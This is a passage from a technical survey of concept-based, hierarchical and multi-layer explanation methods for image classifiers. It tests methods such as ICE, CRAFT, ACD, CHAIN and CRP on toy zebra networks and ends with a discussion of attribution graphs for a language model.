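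*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, which runs whole images rather than segments through the network. ICE treats the activations at each location as a row of X, then applies NMF. Because UV approximates the original activations, the researchers can feed it through the rest of the network and see how much the predictions change. ACE can't be checked this way because it discards some segments and records only which cluster each remaining segment belongs to.

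The importance of a concept is the derivative of the class score along its direction, averaged over locations and images. Zhang and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer of networks in which only pooling and one weighted sum follow. There the derivative is the same for every image, and the class score splits exactly into

score = Σ_i ū_i w_i + r + b.

Here ū_i is the average strength of concept i over the image, w_i is its weight for the class and b is a constant. The remainder r is the part of the score that no concept explains. ICE illustrates each concept with the training images that have the highest ū_i and highlights the areas where the concept is strong.

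On ResNet-50, PCA reproduced the original predictions best, NMF came close and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts per class, classifying from the restored activations lowered accuracy by about 2 to 5% for PCA and NMF, although only the top five classes were candidates in this test.

The arithmetic is exact at the last layer, but by then the network may already have merged the concepts of interest. At the last step of A and D, ICE would attribute the output only to "zebra" and "grass", as the unit labels did, and not to stripes. One layer earlier, stripes and shape are still separate, but the choice between derivatives and deletion starts to affect the result.

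*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues) addresses this merging by decomposing a concept further in an earlier layer, a form of multi-step explanation. Its basic factorisation also uses NMF, but on crops. It takes the images that the model assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, cuts out random rectangles and enlarges them to full size. Networks are often trained on enlarged crops, so these inputs should be less abnormal than ACE's padded segments. CRAFT then averages each channel over the crop, so the position of a pattern no longer matters.

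Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This criticism is hard to reconcile with ICE's design, which uses one set of directions for all locations, so patches of grass with the same activations would get the same concept wherever they are.

CRAFT shows the image crops in which each concept is strongest, and adds a heatmap of where the concept appears in a given photograph. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap did not explain the mistake. CRAFT found two concepts that the researchers called "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in photographs of people shovelling. The researchers chose these names by interpreting the crops, but the concepts suggest a plausible reason for the error that can be tested with new photographs.

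### Sobol indices

Fel and colleagues also reject the derivative as a measure of importance, because the gradients of deep networks are noisy and get noisier the further a layer is from the output. In each of many trials, CRAFT multiplies the strength of each concept by a separate random number between 0 and 1 and records the output. A concept's total Sobol index is the average variance of the output when only that concept's multiplier changes, divided by the output's total variance.

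For the clear zebra on grass, with stripes, shape and grass as the concepts, the indices are:

| Network | Stripes | Horse shape | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.94 | 0 | 0.06 |
| C | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

The indices for A and D add up to more than 1 because the variance that stripes and shape cause together is counted in both. The Sobol indices distinguish all four networks, which neither derivatives nor deletion can do alone. Half a horse shape is enough to switch off D's blocking unit completely, so dimming the shape does less damage in D than in A.

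But A and D get different index values only because they behave differently at intermediate values, which the toy detectors normally never return. Activations in a real network vary continuously, so the difference might matter there. Even then, a reader who saw 0.57 and 0.49 would have no reason to suspect a blocking unit.

### ConceptSHAP: concepts that preserve accuracy

ACE, ICE and CRAFT first find concepts that describe the activations and then ask whether they matter for the class. Yeh and colleagues search directly for concepts that are sufficient for the predictions. For each patch of an image, they measure how closely its activations align with each concept direction and set weak matches to 0. A small added network turns these numbers back into activations, which then pass through the rest of the original classifier. Training adjusts the directions and the added network to maximise

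log P(correct label) + λ₁·(closeness of each concept to its nearest patches) − λ₂·(similarity between different concepts).

The λ₁ term encourages each concept to have a tight group of patches that represent it well, and a person looks at these patches to name the concept. The λ₂ term discourages duplicate concepts.

ConceptSHAP measures each concept's importance by dividing a completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values. The completeness score is roughly the share of the classifier's above-chance accuracy that remains when only the concepts are available. If the class depends on the "exclusive or" of two concepts, neither is useful alone but together they are fully sufficient, so ConceptSHAP correctly gives each 1/2.

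ConceptSHAP has a different problem on the zebra networks. Suppose half of the images show zebras and the other half show neither stripes nor a horse shape, with grass equally common in both. Either stripes or shape is then enough to determine the right answer. The added network can learn that the two always occur together and fill in whichever is missing. For all four networks, ConceptSHAP therefore gives stripes and shape 1/2 each and grass 0, even though B never uses shape. Like the conditional version of SHAP, it measures how much a concept reveals about the label, not how the network uses that concept.

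### Sparse autoencoders and unstable dictionaries

NMF works well for one class at a time but is slow on very large collections. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the factorisation by ordinary training. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, give the standard form. With x for a list of activations, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Vz + b.

The entries of z are the strengths of the features, and the columns of V, which together form the dictionary, are their directions. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² and keeps z sparse, for instance by penalising large entries or keeping only the k largest (a TopK SAE). The dictionary can be several times larger than the number of channels, so features that share channels can each have their own direction.

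Finding which of an SAE's features matter for a class takes a further step, such as computing the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature, or deleting the feature and measuring how the score changes. To name a feature, a person looks at the images and locations where it is strongest. In DINOv2, a large vision transformer, one feature responded to shadows of dogs and another to barbers but not their customers. With 16,000 features, checking every name by hand is hardly practical.

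Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained the same SAE four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and found that the runs produced different dictionaries. They paired the features of different runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts, a TopK SAE scored 0.54. Two variants of NMF scored about 0.93 but explained only 55% and 67% of the variance in the activations, compared with 90% for the SAE.

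The researchers interpret a value near 0.5 to mean that, in a new run, about half of the concepts reappear and the rest are new. The same average could arise if every feature had a counterpart 60 degrees away. Either way, an explanation based on a particular feature may not be repeatable. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close match in another, where the highest similarity was 0.58.

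To make the directions more stable, the archetypal SAE requires each one to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. To make this practical, the method first condenses the data to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version, which allows small deviations from these averages, raised stability to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction, still explaining 89% of the variance.

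ClasSAE instead uses class labels during training, so the SAE learns both its dictionary and a table linking features to classes. Stępień and colleagues suspect that SAEs are unreliable partly because nothing outside the activations guides them, but they did not test whether labels make the dictionary more stable. Class labels can link a feature to "zebra", but they can't show whether it represents the stripes or the shape.

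### What discovery would find in the zebra networks

ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually work on images of a single class. In clear photographs of zebras, the body always has the activations (1, 1, 0) for stripes, shape and grass, and the ground has (0, 0, 1). Two concepts reproduce these activations perfectly, and one of them combines stripes and shape. Deleting this combined concept lowers the score by 4 points in every network. The score's derivative with respect to it is 8 in A and 4 in B, C and D, the same values that Grad-CAM's map has at the body.

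The factorisation therefore brings back the problem that concepts were meant to solve. It may even make it worse, because someone still has to name the concept. A person who sees a row of zebra flanks may well call the concept "stripes", and the explanation "stripes contributed 4 points" would then be false for network C.

Adding the faint photographs, with activations of (0.5, 0.2, 0) at the body, makes it possible to find three concepts. These can be stripes, shape and grass, or they can be "clear zebra", "faint zebra" and grass. Both sets reproduce every activation exactly and contain no negative numbers, so NMF could return either, and the outcome may depend on the random start.

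The archetypal constraint would select "clear zebra" and "faint zebra". No weighted average of these activations has stripes without any shape, so the constraint rules out a pure stripe direction. The dictionary would be stable but would lack the concept the user is looking for. A wider set of images would help. If the data also included striped deckchairs and brown horses, the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) would occur on their own. Stripes and shape would then be the only pair of non-negative directions that could account for all the images, with or without the archetypal constraint.

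## Hierarchies of image regions and of categories

The concepts in the previous section, such as stripes, shape and grass, form a flat list. Hierarchical explanations arrange their parts in levels. Depending on the method, these levels can be nested regions of the input, such as a horse's head inside the whole horse; concepts, running from "husky" through "dog" to "animal" or from a class to its named parts; or layers of the network, which the next section covers.

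### Growing regions by contextual decomposition

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds a tree of input parts for one prediction. In the paper's toy example, "not very good", the group "very good" has a strongly positive score, and adding "not" makes the score negative. A list with one score per word could not show this reversal.

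ACD needs a score for any group of pixels or words. It splits every activation in the network into β, the share that comes from the group, and γ, the share that comes from everything else. A layer with weights W and a constant b multiplies both shares by the weights and divides the constant between them in proportion to their size:

β′ = Wβ + b·|Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|).

At a ReLU, the group keeps ReLU(β), and γ gets whatever remains of the activation. The value of β at the class score is the group's score. The tree then grows in four steps:

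1. Score every part on its own. For ImageNet photographs, the parts are small superpixels, because starting from single pixels would take too long.
2. Add the groups with the highest scores to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring part, and rank the extended groups by how much the new part raises the score.
4. Add the best of them to the tree and repeat step 3. For images, stop after a fixed number of rounds and merge the remaining groups one by one.

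Take the photograph of a brown horse beside a striped deckchair on grass, and network A. The unit ReLU(s + h − 1) receives 1 from the chair and 1 from the horse, so each of them takes half of the constant −1. The chair's share is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and multiplying by 4 gives a score of 2. The horse also gets 2, and the grass gets 1. Joining the chair and the horse raises the score by 2, while joining either of them to the grass raises it by only 1. The chair and the horse therefore merge first, with a score of 4, and the grass completes the tree at 5. The same calculation for all four networks gives:

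| Network | Chair | Horse | Chair and horse | Grass | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

D gets the same tree as B, although D needs the horse. The horse gets no credit because it keeps D's blocking unit off, and a unit that is off passes nothing on. The tree for A is also misleading. Its scores of 2 for the chair and 2 for the horse add up to 4, as if each contributed separately, but neither has any effect without the other.

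Singh and colleagues point out that the merging procedure also works with other scores. One option is the network's output when only the group is visible. With this score, the chair and the horse in A score 0 each and 4 together, so the tree shows that they matter only in combination, which the Shapley values (2, 2, 1) could not show. But D gives the same numbers as A, so this tree cannot reveal the blocking unit either.

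ACD's trees can suggest such combinations in real photographs. A VGG-16 classifier labelled a picture of an ice hockey player "puck". The patches containing the puck and the player's skates each counted towards that class, but the "puck" score rose clearly above those of the other likely classes only when the two patches merged. The classifier had apparently learnt that skates are good evidence for a puck.

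Singh and colleagues also asked 11 graduate students to pick the more accurate of two networks from their explanations. On ImageNet, the students did better than guessing only with ACD, one of the four methods tested, but its lead over the other three could have been due to chance (p-values from 0.07 to 0.15).

### Owen values

Shapley values can also follow a tree. Owen values, the variant for grouped parts, average only over the orders that keep each group together. If every group splits into two, T₁ and T₂, the value of a part i in T₁ is

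Ω_i(Q, T) = ½·Ω_i(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½·Ω_i(Q, T₁),

where Q is the set of parts already present. The calculation moves down the tree until it reaches a region that it does not split further, and there it measures how much adding the region to Q changes the score. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, derive this formula and show that working through a balanced tree of depth d takes on the order of 4^d evaluations of the model. In practice, programs set a budget and split only the regions with the largest values.

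For example, cut the brown horse into a front and a hind half, and suppose that the shape detector needs both. Leaving out the grass, network A's score is 4 if the chair and both halves are present and 0 otherwise. The results depend on which parts the tree groups together:

| Method | Chair | Front half | Hind half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, no tree | 1⅓ | 1⅓ | 1⅓ |
| Owen values, the two halves grouped | 2 | 1 | 1 |
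| Owen values, chair and front half grouped | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the chair joins after the whole horse in half of the orders, which gives ½·4 = 2. The front half joins last in only a quarter of them, which gives 1. Grouping the halves has the advantage that the horse's total stays at 2 however finely it is divided. With plain Shapley values, cutting the horse in half raises its total to 2⅔. But the last row comes from the same network and photograph, with only the tree changed.

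The choice of tree is therefore part of the explanation, as the choice of superpixels is in LIME. SHAP's Partition explainer repeatedly halves rectangles. Rashid and colleagues start from single pixels and merge neighbouring regions, preferring pairs that are small and compact and have a narrow range of colours. They don't use the network to choose these merges, but they later use its scores to choose which regions to split. The merging rule may work badly on a zebra's coat, because joining a black stripe to a white one produces a region with a very wide range of brightness.

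Twenty people ranked four kinds of heatmap by how well each helped them understand a prediction. They put the colour-based tree first in 51% of cases, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the halved rectangles in 6%. These rankings measure plausibility, which gives an obvious advantage to a map that follows an object's outline.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, give a different reason for grouping pixels. They argue that plain Shapley values wrongly assign about 0 to every pixel in a region when neighbouring pixels can substitute for one another. But the null-player rule assigns 0 only to a pixel that never changes the score, whichever other pixels are present. If that were true of every pixel in the region, adding them one by one would never change the score, so the region as a whole would have no effect.

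### h-Shap: searching an image by quarters

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) uses a tree of image regions to save time. Its method, h-Shap, divides the image into quadrants and computes their Shapley values, which takes 2⁴ = 16 evaluations. It keeps the quadrants whose value is above a threshold, divides each into four again, and continues down to a minimum size. The remaining regions get equal shares of the map. For an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with a single relevant pixel, the search takes at most 160 evaluations.

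The result equals the exact Shapley values if the classifier responds whenever at least one relevant part is visible. For example, a single infected cell is enough to make a blood test positive. Teneggi and colleagues tried h-Shap on three such tasks: finding crosses among other shapes, malaria parasites in blood smears, and green traffic lights. It marked the right objects more accurately than the other methods and ran 10 to 100 times faster than other Shapley-based ones.

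Network A breaks this assumption because it needs a chair and a horse together. Suppose the chair, the horse, the grass and the sky each fill one quadrant. The first round gives these quadrants values of 2, 2, 1 and 0. In the next round, h-Shap divides the chair's quadrant while the rest of the image stays hidden. Without the horse, no piece of the chair changes the score, so h-Shap discards every piece. The same happens to the horse. If small patches still activate the grass detector, the final map for a score of 5 marks only the grass.

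Teneggi and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the map of an infected cell fails once the regions are too small for the classifier to recognise part of the cell.

ACD, Owen values and h-Shap all attribute predictions to image regions, because each node in their trees is a region with a number attached. Dividing a zebra into head, trunk and legs only produces smaller regions that still contain both stripes and shape.

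### HINT: from "husky" to "animal"

A hierarchy of categories avoids regions by working with meanings. Wang, Lee and Qi, in *HINT*, ask which units respond to broad categories such as "animal" in networks that learnt only narrow labels such as "husky". They take the categories from WordNet, a database that records, among other things, that a husky is a dog and a dog is an animal. HINT then has three steps:

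1. For each image of a category, use gradients to find the locations in a chosen layer that matter most for the category, and collect the activations there. The activations at the other locations serve as background.
2. For each category, train a linear classifier to separate its activations from those of the other categories and the background.
3. Score each unit by a method based on Shapley values. Keep a random set of the other units, scramble the rest, and measure how much the classifier's output changes when the unit is present.

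Step 3 averages the size of the change and ignores its sign, so the scores do not add up to the classifier's output and cannot show that a unit counts against a category.

In VGG-19, unit 445 of a late layer had high scores for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". Another unit contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier also marked the wheels of cars. The "mammal" classifier had an F1 score of 0.04 (1 is perfect) on an early layer and about 0.8 on the late one.

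Wang and colleagues conclude that networks learn the hierarchy without being taught it. The shared units are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because every picture of a dog is also an example of a mammal and an animal. A unit that responds only to dogs could help the dog, mammal and animal classifiers.

As a check, they used the "animal" classifier to locate birds in photographs. With ResNet-50 it located the bird correctly in up to 80.2% of the images, compared with 73.7% for the best specialised method. With Inception-v3 it reached only 56.2%, compared with 70.7%. Good results on this test show that the activations encode where an animal is, but not that the network uses this information to choose its own labels.

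HINT's scores describe the added classifiers, so they would not distinguish between the zebra networks. The last convolutional layer produces the same activations in A, B, C and D, so if step 1 picks the same locations, HINT trains the same classifiers and gives the units the same scores. HINT also cannot test for stripes, because it handles only the network's own classes and the broader categories above them.

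### HOLMES: a class and its parts

Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *HOLMES*, go down from the class instead, to parts such as "head" and "legs". The procedure is:

1. Look up the visible parts of the predicted class in a database, and drop parts that lie inside larger ones, such as the mouth inside the head.
2. Collect pictures of each part, either by cropping annotated photographs or by searching the web for phrases such as "sorrel head".
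3. Keep the network's convolutional layers as they are, and train a new classifier on top of them to recognise the parts.
4. For a given photograph, apply Grad-CAM to the new classifier to find each part. Paint over the area with grey and measure how far the original network's confidence in the class falls.

A HOLMES explanation lists the parts that the new classifier recognises reliably and whose removal lowers the explained network's confidence by more than 10%. Unlike HINT, HOLMES alters the image and measures how that network responds.

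For a VGG-16 classifier, removing one part lowered the confidence by an average of 49% on 13 classes with annotated parts, and by 42% on 81 ImageNet classes with pictures from the web. These drops need some caution because the grey patch used to remove a part covers the top 17% of the heatmap, whatever the size of the part, and neighbouring parts can get nearly the same patch. In one picture of a horse, the patches for legs and hooves were very similar, so the two drops came largely from removing the same area.

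The zebra was the least successful of the 81 classes. Greying out even its most important part lowered the confidence by an average of only 23%, compared with 95% for the Persian cat. This is likely because stripes cover the whole animal, so many remain when one patch is removed. The zebra's list of parts (tail, legs, fur, hooves, feet and head) includes neither "stripes" nor "horse shape", although greying out the head removes some of both.

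### Models built around a concept hierarchy

Other methods build the hierarchy into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes the label from those predictions. Three designs from 2026 add levels. HiCEM looks for narrower concepts within the model's representation of a broader one, so people need to label only the broad concepts. Deep-HiCEM extends this to more than two levels. HIL-CBM predicts a general label from broad concepts and a specific label from narrower ones.

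The model computes the label from the concepts, so a person can correct a wrong concept, broad or narrow, and the model will recompute the label. HINT and HOLMES do not allow this, because the original network does not use the classifiers they add.

A concept bottleneck model's explanations apply only to that model. Suppose someone trains one on ordinary photographs of zebras and grassland to find out how network B works. Stripes and horse shapes always occur together in these photographs, so the new model may rely on both. Its explanation would then be accurate for the new model but not for B, which ignores shape, even though the two would agree on every ordinary photograph.

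### Containment or computation

A hierarchy is a multi-step explanation only if its links describe computation in the network. In ACD and h-Shap, a link means that one region contains another. In HINT, the link between "husky" and "dog" comes from WordNet and would be the same for an untrained network. In HOLMES, the link between "head" and "horse" likewise comes from a database. Greying out the head shows that the horse score depends on those pixels, but the network may respond to them without representing a head at any stage.

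Researchers can test a link by changing the lower item inside the network and checking whether the higher one responds as the link implies. "Stripes and a horse shape make a zebra" sounds right for all four toy networks. In network A, setting the stripe unit to 0 switches off the unit that combines stripes and shape. In network C, the same change has no effect on the zebra score, so the link between stripes and "zebra" is true of zebras but does not describe how C computes the score.

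## Explanations that run through several layers

An explanation that follows a decision through several layers has to establish which earlier concepts each later concept depends on. *CHAIN* (Wang, Cui and Wang, 2020), short for concept-harmonized hierarchical inference, explains why a network assigned a photograph to a kind of scene, such as "pasture", by working backwards from the scene to objects, their parts, the parts' materials and the materials' colours. To find which concepts depend on which, it switches off units in one layer and records the effect on a concept in the next.

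### CHAIN step by step

CHAIN assigns one kind of concept to each of five layers: scenes to the output, objects to the last convolutional layer, and parts, materials and colours to successively earlier layers. Its labelled examples come from Broden, the dataset that network dissection uses.

To match a concept to a layer's units, CHAIN learns one weight per unit, so that the weighted sum of the activations predicts whether the concept is present. Write a_n for the layer's activations on example n, and z_n for the label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The weights t minimise

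½ Σ_n (t·a_n − z_n)² + λ‖t‖₁.

The last term adds up the sizes of the weights, as in lasso, so that each concept depends on only a few units.

CHAIN then takes a concept in a later layer, such as "horse", and switches off random sets of units in the layer before it. A list e records which units are on (1) and which are off (0). For each trial, x_n contains the average activations of the earlier units after the switching, and y_n is the resulting average strength of "horse". The importance w of the earlier units minimises

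½ Σ_n h(e_n)·(w·x_n − y_n)² + λ‖w‖₁, where h(e) = exp(−‖e − 1‖²/σ²).

This is LIME's regression with units instead of superpixels and a later concept instead of the class score.

So far, w only says which units matter. CHAIN therefore rewrites it in terms of the earlier layer's concepts. The columns of a table Φ are the weights t of these concepts, and CHAIN looks for contributions α that minimise

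‖Φα − w‖², with at most ε contributions other than 0.

For example, suppose the earlier layer has three units, with weights (1, 1, 0) for "torso" and (0, 0, 1) for "leg". If w for "horse" is (2, 2, 1), then "torso" contributes 2 and "leg" contributes 1, because 2·(1, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 1). CHAIN repeats the procedure down to the colours.

For materials and colours, it keeps only the concept with the largest value of w·t. Wang and colleagues treat this as the same calculation with ε = 1, but the two agree only if all the vectors t have the same magnitude and the best-fitting contribution is positive. The shortcut also cannot select a concept that counts against the later one when any other concept counts in its favour.

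For one photograph that the network classified as a pasture, CHAIN traced the decision to a house, grass and a fence. It also traced the horse to "torso", the torso to the material "skin", and the skin to the colour "orange". This explanation uses concepts and has several steps. But Wang and colleagues set the order from colours to scenes by deciding in advance which layer each kind of concept belongs to, so the order is not a finding about the network. Even a network that used colour mainly in a late layer would get an explanation with the same five levels.

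### What the evaluation of CHAIN tests

Wang and colleagues applied CHAIN to a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Their evidence is mostly example explanations. For each of two houses with swimming pools, for instance, CHAIN listed "house" and "swimming pool".

The numerical results are distances between the average weights w for different groups of 20 photographs. For the "house" score, the weights for houses by a roadside and houses with a hedge were 0.07 apart, while those for houses with a pool were 0.13 from the roadside group and 0.11 from the hedge group. The weights for the "orchard" score on photographs of orchards were 0.24 to 0.27 from all three. Wang and colleagues point out that these distances match how different the scenes look.

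Such a match is evidence of plausibility, and the largest distances are unsurprising because they compare explanations of two different outputs. The evaluation does not test faithfulness. It does not report how well w predicts the effect of switching off new combinations of units, how closely Φα reproduces w, or whether removing "torso" from the activations weakens "horse". The switching experiment does intervene on the network, but it acts on units, and CHAIN adds the concept names afterwards.

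### CHAIN on networks A and D

In the zebra-on-grass example, the class score is the later concept and the three detectors are the earlier units. A and D return the same score for every combination of these units, so CHAIN fits the same weights to both, whatever the kernel width and penalty.

With all eight combinations counted equally and no penalty, CHAIN's weights are 1.5 for stripes, 1.5 for shape and 0.5 for grass. LIME would give 2, 2 and 1. The weights differ because CHAIN's formula has no intercept, so its fit has to predict 0 when everything is off. With a very narrow kernel, CHAIN's weights approach 2⅔, 2⅔ and −⅓. Grass then appears to count against "zebra", although adding it always raises the score by a point.

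Including D's middle layer doesn't help on this photograph, because the blocking unit v is already at 0 and the penalty sets its weight to 0. On the striped deckchair, v is on. With equal counting and no penalty, the weights there are 2.5 for stripes, −1.5 for v and 1.5 for grass, so the regression does find the blocking unit.

But the last step hides it again. Broden has no concept for "no horse shape", and the best evidence for "horse" in this layer is that v is off. If the labelled examples contain all eight combinations of stripes, shape and grass equally often, the weights for "horse" are 0.5 for stripes, −0.5 for v and 0.5 for grass. Rewriting the result in terms of concepts then gives contributions of 1 for stripes, 3 for "horse" and 0 for grass. The negative link from v has become a positive link from "horse", as in network A.

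### Sub-concepts and sensitivities

CRAFT, which factorises activations into concepts, also works through several layers. It takes the 10% of image crops in which a concept is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer to find sub-concepts. In the resulting hierarchy, each node is a direction in activation space, and a link means that the sub-concept occurs in crops of the larger concept.

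Fel and colleagues tested this recursion on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, who had to find the odd one out among five image crops. The experts were right 70% of the time with the original concepts and 75% with the sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The non-experts improved from 61% to 67% (p = 0.043). Asked whether a crop fitted better with a concept or its sub-concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. These results suggest the sub-concepts are more uniform, but they don't show that the network builds the larger concept from them.

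Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, object that CRAFT does not measure how much a sub-concept contributes. Their method finds concepts in each chosen layer and assigns a number to every link between them. It divides the images of a class into segments using a late layer's activations, then divides each segment further using earlier layers. Clusters of similar segments become the nodes.

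To measure a link, VCC trains a CAV for the earlier concept, as TCAV does. The link is the share of the later concept's segments for which a small step along the CAV brings the later layer's activations closer to the centre of that concept's cluster. (The published formula uses the derivative of the distance, so it needs a minus sign to match this description.) A link of 0 is therefore as ambiguous as a TCAV score of 0.

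In the main experiment, Kowal and colleagues weakened one random concept in each of four layers, for 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they weakened random directions, so the concepts matter to the network's predictions. To test the links, they compared the average strength of a concept's paths to the class with the total class score its segments received on their own. The two were positively correlated, but the total also grows with the number of segments, so a concept may score highly just because it has many segments.

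VCC's graphs typically narrow to about two concepts near the output, usually one for the object and one for the background. Computing a graph took 15 minutes for four layers and 36 hours for all layers.

### Dividing an activation into shares

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced, treats each channel as a concept. It starts from the class score and divides it backwards through the network. If unit j has relevance R_j, an earlier unit i with activation a_i and connecting weight w_ij receives

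R_i←j = (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) · R_j.

CRP can restrict this flow to one channel to show which earlier channels supplied that channel's relevance. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a channel labelled "animal on branch" drew on earlier channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Relevance can also be negative. In a photograph of a remote control, channels for round buttons counted towards the class and a channel for keyboard keys counted against it.

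Achtibat and colleagues tested some channels by switching them off. One classifier had apparently used a watermark to recognise a photograph of a safe. When they switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, they found that these channels helped the network recognise this safe but were not necessary. The same experiment could have tested a link between two channels, but they recorded only the effect on the classes.

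For the zebra on grass, CRP's formula gives stripes, shape and grass the values (2, 2, 1) in A and (4, 0, 1) in D. The values in D are the same as in B because, as in ACD, the shape gets no credit for keeping the blocking unit off.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid approximate links by building the concepts into a new model. Sparse autoencoders sit between its layers, and later layers receive only the concept activations. The other layers are of a type called B-cos, which has no added constants and whose output is exactly a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on the input. If U_k(p) is the activation of concept k at position p and W_k(p) is its weight on this image, then

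class score = Σ_k Σ_p W_k(p)·U_k(p).

The inner sum is the contribution of concept k. The same calculation divides a later concept's activation among earlier concepts. In one photograph of a school bus, an early "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the class score, and a "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of a later "wheel" concept's activation. Adding the autoencoders reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%.

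These shares are exact, but they don't predict the effect of deleting a concept, because deleting one also changes the weights on the others. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested deletion on eight images from each of 50 classes. The class score fell faster when they deleted concepts in order of their contributions than when they ranked them by gradients or Sobol indices. In early layers, a few concepts that were active on every image caused much of the drop, but contributions still gave the best order when the researchers left those concepts in place. The experiment did not test the links between concepts in different layers.

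Like those of a concept bottleneck model, FaCT's explanations apply only to the model itself. FaCT could not reproduce the steps of network A or D, which both need an added constant.

### Concepts that merely occur together

*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) calculates the links between concepts from correlations. Each node is a concept from a fixed list, measured at one filter. For each filter, the method makes a picture of the pattern the filter has learnt, overlays it on the input image and runs the result through the network. An added module then scores how strongly each concept is present. The link between a concept at one filter and a concept at a filter in a neighbouring layer is the absolute rank correlation of their scores across many images. A negative correlation therefore produces the same link as a positive correlation of equal size.

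On handwritten digits, ConceptFlow found a path from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape" to "digit 7". But images of a 7 contain all of these concepts, so their scores may well rise and fall together even if the network never uses one to compute another. Many of ConceptFlow's links also run from broad concepts to simple ones, and filter pairs with links in both directions were the most common. The concepts' presence in the same images is a simpler explanation for this than the interaction between levels that Mu and colleagues suggest, because a network of this kind computes only forwards.

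They tested the paths by deleting the weights between linked filters. In the task of telling odd digits from even ones, accuracy fell to about 50% after they deleted nearly 30% of the weights. Accuracy was still about 60% after they deleted nearly 95% of the connections without a conceptual path. The linked filters therefore matter, but each deleted weight connects two whole filters, so the test cannot show that one particular concept produces another.

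The results on animal photographs are weaker. Deleting the linked weights did not cause the steepest fall in accuracy, though it eventually reduced accuracy to 40%. Mu and colleagues consider the deletion especially damaging because that score is worse than guessing, but the two answers were split 60 to 40, so a network that always gave the rarer one would also score 40%.

Changing the earlier concept inside the network while keeping the image fixed can help show whether it causes the later concept or is only correlated with it. If they are correlated only because they respond to the same images, the later concept should not change. However, an unchanged later concept is weaker evidence against causation if the network has another path that can take over.

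| Method | Can a link be negative? | What the main experiment changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIN | Yes, except where it keeps one concept | The photographs | Distance between explanations |
| CRAFT | Links have no number | The concepts that people see | People's judgments |
| VCC | No | Concepts in four layers | Accuracy |
| CRP | Yes | Channels | Confidence in several classes |
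| ConceptFlow | No | Weights between filters | Accuracy |
| FaCT | Yes | Concepts in one layer | Class score and accuracy |

None of these experiments directly tests a link between concepts by changing a concept in one layer and measuring the effect on a named concept in a later one.

### Attribution graphs for language models

Researchers have made this kind of check on language models. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could not interpret the model's individual units, so they trained a replacement model in which a large set of sparse features imitates part of each layer's computation. These features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they predict what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations.

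An attribution graph shows how active features contributed to one another and to the output on a single text. The features don't fully reproduce the original model's computation, so the graph also contains error terms that supply the rest. With them, the total matches the original model's output on that text, but nobody knows what an error term represents. The method also copies the original model's pattern of which words pass information to which, without explaining that pattern.

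In the best-known example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model did not rely only on the step through Texas. The researchers grouped and named the features by hand.

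To check the graph, they intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Texas features weakened the features for "Austin". Replacing them with California features, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because replacing features that merely accompanied the answer should not have changed it to another state's capital.

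Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, so the published examples are a selection of successes. They also report that even successful graphs covered only a small part of what the model does.

### The blocking unit in network D

A multi-step explanation that distinguishes A from D must include the unit v. In A, stripes and shape both have positive links to the unit that combines them. In D, shape has a negative link to v, and v has a negative link to the unit ReLU(s − v). If a graph leaves out v and merges the two negative links into one, shape appears to have a positive link, as in A.

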